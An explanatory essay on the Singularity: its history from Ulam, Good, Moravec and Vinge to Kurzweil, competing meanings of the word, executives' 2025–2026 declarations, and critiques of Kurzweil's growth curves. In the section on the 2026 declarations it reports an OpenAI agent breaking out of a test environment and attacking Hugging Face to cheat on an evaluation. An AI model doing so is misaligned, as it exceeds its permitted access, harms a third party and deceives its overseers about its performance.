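# The Singularity and the prediction that it will transform humanity

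## The prediction and its history

The Singularity is a predicted turning point in technology, after which machines more intelligent than people improve themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a computer to match human intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the Singularity at around 2045 and describes it as a merger between people and machines. He predicts that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, will by then connect brains to "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving people millions of times the computing power of their biological brains.

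A 2024 TIME profile traced Kurzweil's 2029 forecast to 1999, when leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton thought it would take much longer. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil said that 2029 was starting to look like "a conservative view". In September 2026, he still stood by that forecast and by his prediction of a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, 2026).

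Kurzweil expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. The cover of his 2024 book places superintelligence, a machine far better than the most capable human at nearly all such work, in the 2030s. The "millionfold" increase in intelligence is harder to define, because computing power can be measured in calculations per second but intelligence has no agreed unit. Nobody knows what a person with a million times the computing power could do, or how much of the extra power a brain could use.

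In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements from Elon Musk in January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, and the founders of the payments company Stripe in August, who dated it to the first of January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of "the foothills". In this looser sense, which is closer to the original idea, the word means that AI drives change faster than people can keep up with, and that could be true without people merging with machines.

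### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first took on this meaning in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary Ulam wrote for his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology progressing ever faster and changing how people live. This seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence in a long obituary, and it doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

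In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one in turn. Good called the resulting rapid rise to superintelligence an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. In his argument, people are mainly left behind. The machine would be the last invention they need ever make, and he believed their survival depended on building it early, but his argument involves no change to their minds.

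Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would be equivalent to humans within forty years, or by about 2028. He based the date on the price of computers, and later explained his reasoning in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The retina detects edges and movement, and a computer needed about a billion operations per second to do the same job. Moravec scaled this up by number of neurons to get ten trillion operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in computing costs until a $10,000 machine could manage that, and arrived at about 2020 or 2030.

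Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed considerably. In the 1970s he put it at one trillion operations per second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. In the 1990s he raised the figure to a hundred trillion, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, but a faster fall in computing costs kept the date at about 2030. By the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations per second, and none of them thought like a person. Moravec rightly points out that robotics researchers could not use those machines. Still, his method predicts only when the hardware will be available, and it relies on the assumption that the software will follow.

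Moravec foresaw a more drastic outcome for people than Good did. He expected humans and machines to work together ever more closely, and thought some minds might be uploaded, or moved to a computer by copying or gradually replacing the brain. But he thought it would matter little in the long run whether humans stayed part of the process. The extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* describe a "postbiological" future in which humanity's own "artificial progeny" have replaced it.

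Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the name of the event. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* comes from his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that what came after would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The entry also includes a 2001 quotation in which Vinge distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's by saying that the fundamental cause is technology creating something smarter than humans.

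Ten years after the column, Vinge (1993) gave a firmer date in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The last three involve people, and Vinge called building on human intelligence, mainly through networks and interfaces, intelligence amplification. He suspected that this was much easier than creating superhuman intelligence in computers alone, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

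Vinge was unsure what would become of people. Good had qualified his remark about the last invention by requiring that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and argued that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible. In the best case he could think of, humans would become "their own successors", and those who stayed unaltered would be treated kindly. He also described how the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 were perhaps ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress in hardware might level off before any superhuman intelligence emerged.

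Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term and made the merger of humans with machines central to it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, helped by what engineers would learn from scanning the brain. Robots the size of blood cells would extend the brain from inside, and in the 2030s the nonbiological part of people's intelligence would come to predominate. Vinge had already described such a merger, but as one of four routes to the Singularity and something to hope for, whereas Kurzweil expected it. Kahn nonetheless calls the merger a twist that Kurzweil added.

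Kurzweil kept the same date for the Singularity in both of his books about it, but slightly changed what he meant by the term. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes a broad definition from the first book, a period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In the questions and answers Kurzweil wrote to accompany that book, the merger of humans and machines is "just the precursor", and the Singularity itself comes when technical progress becomes too fast for any unenhanced mind to follow. By 2024, he was using the term for the merger itself.

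### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when each doubling takes the same amount of time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three. It grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty, but it remains finite at every date.

If the first doubling of a quantity takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Any number of doublings fits into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 2. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. One formula that fits all these doublings is 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years, and its denominator is zero at t = 2.

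| Time | Doubles every year | Doubling time halves at each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 1½ years | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1¾ years | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1⅞ years | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | no finite value |

The twentieth doubling, which takes the quantity past a million, ends about a minute before the two years are up. The quantity reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If they were a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the quantity would outgrow any exponential but never reach infinity, because the sum of the doubling times has no limit. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a forecaster who fits a hyperbolic curve to the past mostly learns that the pattern has to break before a certain date.

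Vinge's description leans towards hyperbolic growth, because each intelligence creates a better one "on a still-shorter time scale". However, he does not say how much shorter, and he calls the process an "exponential runaway". Kurzweil says explicitly that he means exponential growth, that this does not imply infinity, and that "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

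Kurzweil's exponential curve does not set 2045 apart from 2035 or 2055, whereas a hyperbolic curve would single out a date by going to infinity there. He chose 2045 because he expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objects that it is unclear why this level should bring a profound disruption when the events he predicted for the early 2030s would not.

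### The four premises

Kurzweil's prediction bundles together several claims that could fail separately. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Technology accelerates.
2. Machines overtake people and go on to improve themselves.
3. People take the gains into their own cognition.
4. This changes human nature, meaning whatever makes humans the kind of being they are.

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's first book, the economist John Quiggin did not assume that the second premise leads to the fourth, which is an easy mistake to make. The review, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), attributes the change in "what it means to be human" to artificial intelligence combined with biotechnology that re-engineers bodies and minds. Without the re-engineering, AI could transform the world while leaving people as they were.

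Something like this has already happened in mathematics. In October 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 unsolved problems. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs, and they will do so with the same mental abilities they had before the release. Good's future is that situation on a much larger scale. Moravec's future does not supply the third premise either, at least for anyone who stays biological, because replacing a species is different from changing its nature.

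The third premise requires a cognitive intervention, meaning any deliberate change to how people think, whether by drug, gene, implant, training or tool. Defined that broadly, cognitive interventions are ancient, and literacy is one. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. Kurzweil's merger is an extreme case, and Vinge's essay gives a reason to think it could lag well behind progress in machines. He estimated that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places. Adding a fast channel on top of the brain's existing ones would be "vastly more intractable". Faster computers alone do not remove that obstacle. Kurzweil seems to think superintelligence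 will, since the cover of his 2024 book describes it as "enabling dramatic new interventions in our bodies".

People would also have to accept the merger. Kurzweil told TIME that people generally want to be smarter. According to Kahn, Musk and Altman favor merging because they see it as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. That reasoning could put pressure on people who don't want to be smarter.

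Kurzweil supports the prediction, but his view of human nature fits poorly with its fourth premise. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he said in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He held much the same view in 2005, in a passage reprinted in his *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*. There he says that the distinction between human and machine will disappear, yet the world "will still be human", because seeking to reach beyond present limits is what defines the species. If he is right, the merger would leave human nature intact, however strange people became. The philosopher Susan Schneider, also quoted in the Fortune article, fears that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". Her worry is about whether an individual survives, and it could be justified even if Kurzweil is right about the species.

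## What the word singularity means

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, while Altman said in July 2026 that he was already living in it. They may not disagree, because the word has several meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three of them and described a cautious and a strong version of each.

Kurzweil belongs to what Yudkowsky calls the accelerating change school. Its cautious claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. Its stronger claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

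Vinge uses "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a point beyond which nobody can see the future. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and in his view the future becomes different in kind once something smarter takes over. The strong version of this view holds that no prediction is possible beyond that point. A person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could know what a superhuman mind will do.

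The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. The cautious version claims only that the feedback Good described would happen. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit. If each improvement triggered only 0.9 of another on average, there would be about ten improvements in total before the process died out.

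Yudkowsky points out that the cautious claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 has to assume that smarter-than-human machines won't change the trend. Nobody can know that if Vinge is right, and it is probably false if Good is right, because the machines would do research at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Kurzweil is open to this objection because he expects superintelligence in the 2030s and still describes 2045. He could reply that he extrapolates only computing power, which might stay predictable even if the machines' thoughts don't. But that wouldn't justify predicting the merger, which depends on what people and superintelligent machines decide to do.

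Journalists still confuse these meanings. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) credits Kurzweil with the idea of a break after which technological progress is impossible to predict, but this is much closer to Vinge's idea.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, classifies the word's meanings differently. His loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, so it combines accelerating change with a mild form of the event horizon. His core sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In his strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite at a finite date. Chalmers accepts that the known laws of physics rule this out, though he thinks speed and intelligence could still rise far above human levels.

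### What would show that it had happened

Accelerating change does not arrive at a particular moment. Supporters can look for shrinking gaps between comparable advances, and critics for curves that flatten. Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is an amount of machine intelligence, which he estimates from computing power. The world's computers could reach that amount on schedule without human life having changed much, so reaching it would confirm his calculation but not the transformation he expects.

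Researchers could look for an event horizon by collecting five-year forecasts every year and scoring them. If good forecasters began to do no better than guessing in fields where superhuman systems were working, that would be evidence of a singularity in Vinge's sense. Failed forecasts alone would not be enough, because wars and pandemics also make forecasts fail. Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

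Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Science fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". Ordinary rapid progress could produce all of these signs, and Vinge admitted that his own difficulty in finding ideas ahead of their time might just be a sign of age.

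An intelligence explosion would be easier to recognise while it was happening. AI systems would do more and more of the work of building their successors, and each round would take less time. Progress would also keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stayed the same. This last sign is needed because a laboratory that hires more people and buys more chips should make faster progress anyway. If hardware levelled off instead, as Vinge thought it might, people would live in what looked like a golden age but was also the end of progress.

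The result of an intelligence explosion is harder to identify than the process. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, and no existing test measures so large a gap. In an article for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define his levels of machine intelligence. Chalmers does define them in his paper, but only by assuming, for the sake of argument, that all minds can be placed on one scale.

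Nobody could observe a singularity in the strict sense, because no instrument reads infinity.

### Whether unpredictability is a fact about the world

Vinge wrote that the change would throw away all the previous rules "from the human point of view". Unpredictability of this kind depends on who is trying to predict events, just as a shelf can be out of reach for a child but not for an adult. The existence of superhuman minds would be a fact independent of any observer, though how hard they were to understand would depend on who was looking.

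The event horizon would therefore lie in different places for different people. People who used the machines' advances to enhance their own thinking, as Kurzweil expects them to, would see further ahead than those who did not. If their enhanced abilities kept pace with the machines, they might never reach the horizon.

Also, the horizon probably would not hide everything. In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Hal Finney discussed the comparison of people trying to understand posthumans, descendants so changed that they no longer count as human, to insects trying to understand people. He observed that insects manage rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom do try to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. Insects' model of human behaviour leaves out nearly everything, but it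 works for the few things they need to predict. The Deep Blue example has the same weakness, because a poor player who cannot guess the computer's next move can still predict that it will win.

Vinge's summary in that debate was milder than the claim Yudkowsky later attributed to Vinge's school. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, and that he enjoyed speculating about what came afterwards, though he supposed he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson had a point, since the mild version gives a forecaster little to test, though Finney's insect example is a good reason to doubt the strong version.

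### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that Musk declared in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already past it. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so nobody outside can see in. Vinge used the black hole to describe what people cannot see, but Klainerman takes Musk and Altman to mean the point of no return.

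Altman's essay fits that reading, because it is full of forecasts. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He described progress as "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's picture. He also borrowed from Good when he said that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems themselves build better ones, round after round.

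Altman's forecast for 2026 came true. In September, as Klainerman notes, AI agents at OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, a famous Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. That supports accelerating change more than an intelligence explosion, since a system can solve a famous problem without being able to design its successor. A slowdown in AI lasting several years would count against Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started", but ordinary life continuing as usual would not, because he expects "wonders" to become routine. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, liked much of Altman's essay but objected to its reassurance, since he thinks that by default things will not be fine.

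By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including that incident. Neither man defined the term, so it is hard to say what would refute either claim. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets Altman as saying that AI can now improve itself. On that reading, evidence that people still make the decisive advances in AI research would count against his claim.

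Then, in a podcast released on December 6, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, this was a step back from what he said in 2025, but he was most likely using the word differently. He was now worried about full recursive self-improvement and wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it could go. If that is what he means by the singularity, it could still be ahead even though AI already speeds up research.

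In the same interview, Altman moved closer to Vinge. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted a cap on how far AI can outstrip human intelligence, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future". He did not think the limit had to last forever, because people would get smarter, so he too seems to think the horizon moves with the observer. In 2025 he had used history as a guide to how people would adapt, but in 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he says that history is no longer a reliable reference. He also said that the order of future inventions was unpredictable but the trend seemed certain, which combines Vinge's view with Kurzweil's. He gave no deadline for his claim that we are on the eve of the singularity, and he would not make a confident prediction even about 2029.

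Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he had debated the line beforehand. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he predicts that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. He uses "singularity" to mean a threshold in what machines can do. This is closest to Vinge's meaning, although Vinge required machines that surpass people. Hassabis's claim about the foothills will have been wrong if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s.

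Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, meant something much more modest. In the August letter to investors, Stripe (2026) called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", but dated the singularity to January 1. The brothers cited "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies (quoted in FTAV's *The silicon god delusion*). Stripe had already presented its evidence that spring, on what it called "day 119" of the singularity. The speaker in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026) admits to being "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit", and shows a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month. The number jumped at the start of the pandemic, stayed high, and turned steeply upwards at the beginning of 2026.

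This is accelerating change in its loosest form. A return to the earlier trend would refute it, as would a finding that Stripe had only won customers from its competitors. Even if the boom is real and lasts, Vinge would not have called it a singularity unless superhuman intelligence had caused it.

The most carefully argued declaration that the singularity has begun is a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. Clark quotes Vinge's description of a point "where our models must be discarded", but still tells his audience of economists and bankers what to expect, starting with faster science and great wealth. He therefore uses the word in Chalmers's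 loose sense, with AI as the cause.

For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while getting less from each of them. Clark's case rests on his belief that AI will now reverse this. If research productivity is still falling several years from now, despite AI working at the frontier of science, he will have been wrong.

### Those who deny it

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack did not amount to the singularity, which he said would require an AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The OpenAI models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his criterion is loss of control, which is not one of Yudkowsky's three meanings and could happen without any speedup in progress. An intelligence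 explosion could also begin while people were still in charge.

Klainerman's denial concerns Good's meaning of the word. He points out that "self-improvement" covers several different achievements. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself within a learning framework designed by people. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at rewriting itself. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman compares these systems to the separate components that chemists have produced while trying to create life from ordinary chemicals. The unsolved problem is getting the components to sustain one another without a scientist continually stepping in.

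The comparison shows why a better component does not prove a runaway process. Clark and Klainerman could both be right, because science could speed up enormously with people directing it. Klainerman also sets a stricter condition than Good's argument requires, since an explosion could start while people still contributed, as long as the process needed less and less from them. His own view could also be proved wrong, because he expects people to remain responsible for major improvements in AI that need new ideas.

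### The religious objection

Critics such as the British philosopher John Gray regard the Singularity as a religious end-times story told in technical language. By 2007, Yudkowsky had heard the charge often enough to list "geek religion" as a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, which he thought people invented when they hadn't come across any of the actual arguments. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer introduces Yudkowsky's beliefs alongside a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. The Collisons, aware of the association, distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts".

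Kurzweil's version does resemble a religious promise of salvation, because people escape the limits of their biology at a date many of his readers could live to see. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and admitted he might wish to become one. Good's version fits badly, because an intelligence explosion that leaves people behind offers them no salvation. A surge in new companies also falls well short of an apocalypse.

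The idea's resemblance to religion does not show that it came from religion. Good reasoned from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and Moravec reasoned from the price of computers. Even if the idea did come from religion, it could still be true. Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as premises and a conclusion so that opponents could see what they had to deny, and opponents who only compare it to a religion have not denied any of the premises.

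The origins of a belief matter when the evidence for it is that many clever people hold it. If they would expect the Singularity whatever the facts were, because they want to escape death or feel that they live at the turning point of history, their confidence is weak evidence. The same goes for commercial motives. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought about the future. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe believes being privately held is the best structure for such a consequential moment. None of this refutes Altman or the Collisons, but it is a reason to look at Stripe's chart rather than its founders' enthusiasm.

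The comparison with prophecy is most damaging when believers can reinterpret a failed prediction. Musk's announcement can be reinterpreted in this way because he never said what being in the singularity involves. Kurzweil has at least named two years, 2029 and 2045, and kept to them.

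## The law of accelerating returns and Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil derives both years from his "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats the history of life and technology as a single process in which each stage supplies tools that speed up the next. DNA gave evolution a digital record of its experiments. Much later, humans evolved with both rational thought and opposable thumbs, and their inventions soon changed faster than their genes could. Now engineers use computers to design better computers. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which further speeds up its progress.

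Any single technology improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so a graph of its progress looks like a stretched S. By the 1950s, for example, engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller or cheaper. Kurzweil (2010) argues in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that such a dead end creates pressure to find another approach, which in this case led to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He counts five approaches, or paradigms, in the history of computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Each new S-curve starts to climb steeply as the old one flattens, and Kurzweil claims that a line drawn over the whole series rises exponentially.

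Kurzweil's argument holds only if a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Silicon still dominates, and much of the later improvement came from graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. These chips are a successor of sorts, though not the one he described. That fits his thesis reasonably well, because he claims to predict the trend and not the technology that sustains it.

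He also applies the law to progress in general. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every decade would give about 14,800 years, but he expects the doublings themselves to speed up. Overall progress has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether the quarter-century since his essay brought the 100 years' worth he predicted. Computing is the best place to test the law because its progress can be measured.

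### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's model of computing has two main quantities, the computing power that a dollar buys (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help people learn faster. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so its growth is exponential.

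He next assumes that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The percentage growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. If N = e^(kt), the solution is W = exp((c/k)·e^(kt)), where c and k are constants. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The formula at the end of his derivation is a mistake, because it reduces to a constant raised to the power t², whose percentage growth rate rises only linearly. But his assumptions do imply double exponential growth, and he fits a double exponential curve to the data.

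The assumptions are the weakest part of the argument. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, knowledge grows more slowly than V, and the growth may not even be exponential. Spending on computers also can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time shrank from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000. His fitted curve rises from roughly 0.05 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1939 to 2.5 billion in 2000, which is about 36 doublings, or one every 1.7 years on average. The curve's doubling time had fallen to 1.2 years by 2000 and should be less than eleven months today.

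The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to suit his curves. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding points only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier imagined a calculating device from around 1901 with better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because each machine has a price and a speed, and a critic can add any machine that Kurzweil left out.

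Kurzweil's curve has been less accurate since he published it. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, launched in late 2022 at $1,599 (roughly $1,000 in 2001 money), does about 83 trillion calculations per second at standard 32-bit precision, about 1/240 of what he forecast. At the lower 8-bit precision that many AI models can use, it does about 660 trillion, about 1/30 of his forecast.

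Much of the improvement after 2000 came from the switch to graphics chips, so it helps to compare two graphics cards. Nvidia's 8800 GTX cost $599 in 2006 and did about 350 billion calculations per second. Between that card and the 2022 card, computation per constant dollar grew about 130-fold, doubling every 2.3 years. Counting the newer card's 8-bit calculations shortens the doubling time to about 1.6 years, but that compares different kinds of calculation. Either way, growth was still exponential and very fast, but the doubling time had lengthened when it should have shrunk according to Kurzweil's curve.

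Kurzweil could answer that the brain needs less computing power than he first thought. By 2006 his estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and the low end matches Moravec's figure from the 1990s. By the low estimate, the 2022 card roughly matched the brain's computing power. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even a large error in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years, but a 240-fold gap takes about eight doublings to close, or eighteen years at the recent pace of improvement in 32-bit calculations.

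### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is *Countdown to Singularity*, a chart of major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The earliest steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, those of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp-edged tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands, and by the year 1000 a major shift took a century or two.

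The blogger Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions important enough to change everything should by then have been arriving about once a week. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have suggested that the singularity was happening then.

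To see how this can happen, suppose a country produces exactly one notable invention every year for a thousand years, so the pace of invention never accelerates. A historian there wants a short list of milestones. Recent history seems more detailed to her than ancient history, so she picks one invention from the last three years, one from three to ten years ago, one from ten to thirty, and so on in widening bands. Her list contains inventions from 2, 7, 15, 60, 240 and 800 years ago.

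| Years ago | Years until the next invention on her list | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 560 | 0.70 |
| 240 | 180 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 |

Each gap is between half and three-quarters of the invention's age. Because this ratio is roughly constant, the points form a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with the gaps shrinking towards zero at the day she made the list. A historian with the same habits working centuries earlier would have drawn a similar line ending in her own time. No gap can be longer than the age beside it, because the next invention must already have happened. If the list had included every invention, all the gaps would have been one year and the line would have been flat. So this kind of chart can show a steady rate, but only if the list is equally detailed for every period.

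So the straight line is poor evidence of how much history accelerated, although the Stone Age presumably had fewer inventions per century than the nineteenth century. Kurzweil answered the charge of picking his events by plotting lists from fifteen other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and again got a straight line. But those compilers were all looking back from roughly the same present, and all as humans. The biologist PZ Myers has objected that a chart of the cow's ancestry would have similar milestones for most of its length.

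Kurzweil replied to Drum by email, and to Kelly at greater length. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic scale of time before the present cannot run into the future. He says the chart shows only that acceleration has occurred. He is right about the mathematics, but the chart then has no bearing on 2045. He also cannot take the line literally, because it implies hyperbolic growth and he claims only exponential growth. If each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until the present, the frequency of events grows without limit as the present approaches.

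Kelly also argued that an exponential curve looks about to shoot upwards from any point on it, so the singularity always seems near. Kurzweil agrees that the curve looks the same everywhere but answers that the level still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas growth from 10 million to 20 million affected far more people. That is a fair reply, but one cannot tell from the curve which level would transform human life.

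### Limits, brains and software

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, was working on the same subject before Kurzweil's book appeared. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he recalls that the BBC programme *Horizon* found even his own publications "too speculative". He accuses Kurzweil of a kind of para-science that neglects precise definitions, checked data and estimates of uncertainty. This criticism applies more to Kurzweil's milestone chart than to his computing data.

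Modis's main objection, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. At a tenth of its final height, the standard S-curve has fallen about 10% below the exponential it first followed. Anyone who notices the bend at that point can therefore expect growth to about ten times the current level, but no runaway. Modis thinks some important trends, such as US economic output, have already begun to slow.

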